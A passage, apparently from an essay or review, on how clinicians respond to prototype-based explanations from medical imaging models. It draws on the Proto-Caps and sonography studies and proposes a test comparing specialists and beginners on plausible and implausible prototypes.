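Experts reject some matches that make no medical sense. One sonographer complained that the heat maps and boxes "often bore no relationship to the test image", and another could not see why some prototypes came from completely different stages of pregnancy. But the model was usually more accurate than the sonographers, so a poor match did not mean that its estimate was wrong. Karolczak and Stefanowski hope that a mismatch will make people question the model's answer, but here it could have led clinicians to discard good estimates.

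The explanations in the Proto-Caps study used the radiologists' own criteria, but may have made the model's mistakes more convincing. Nicolson and colleagues recommend explanations that fit clinicians' reasoning more closely, partly so that clinicians respond in similar ways. Such explanations could reduce the confusion some sonographers felt, but could also make a wrong answer look more like sound medical judgement.

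Knowing the subject should still help people catch errors, as it seemed to when they judged familiar digits rather than Kannada ones. Nicolson and colleagues also cite an X-ray study by Susanne Gaube and colleagues, in which explanations could help people who were not specialists in the task but did not significantly improve specialists' performance. None of the prototype studies here compared enough specialists and beginners to settle the question. The Proto-Caps study, for example, had four senior radiologists and two junior ones.

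A better test would show specialists and beginners right and wrong predictions, each with either a plausible or an implausible prototype. If expertise protects people from being misled, specialists should reject more of the wrong predictions than beginners, even when the prototype is plausible. The researchers could also test whether both groups understood the model by hiding some predictions and asking them to work out the model's answers from its prototypes.
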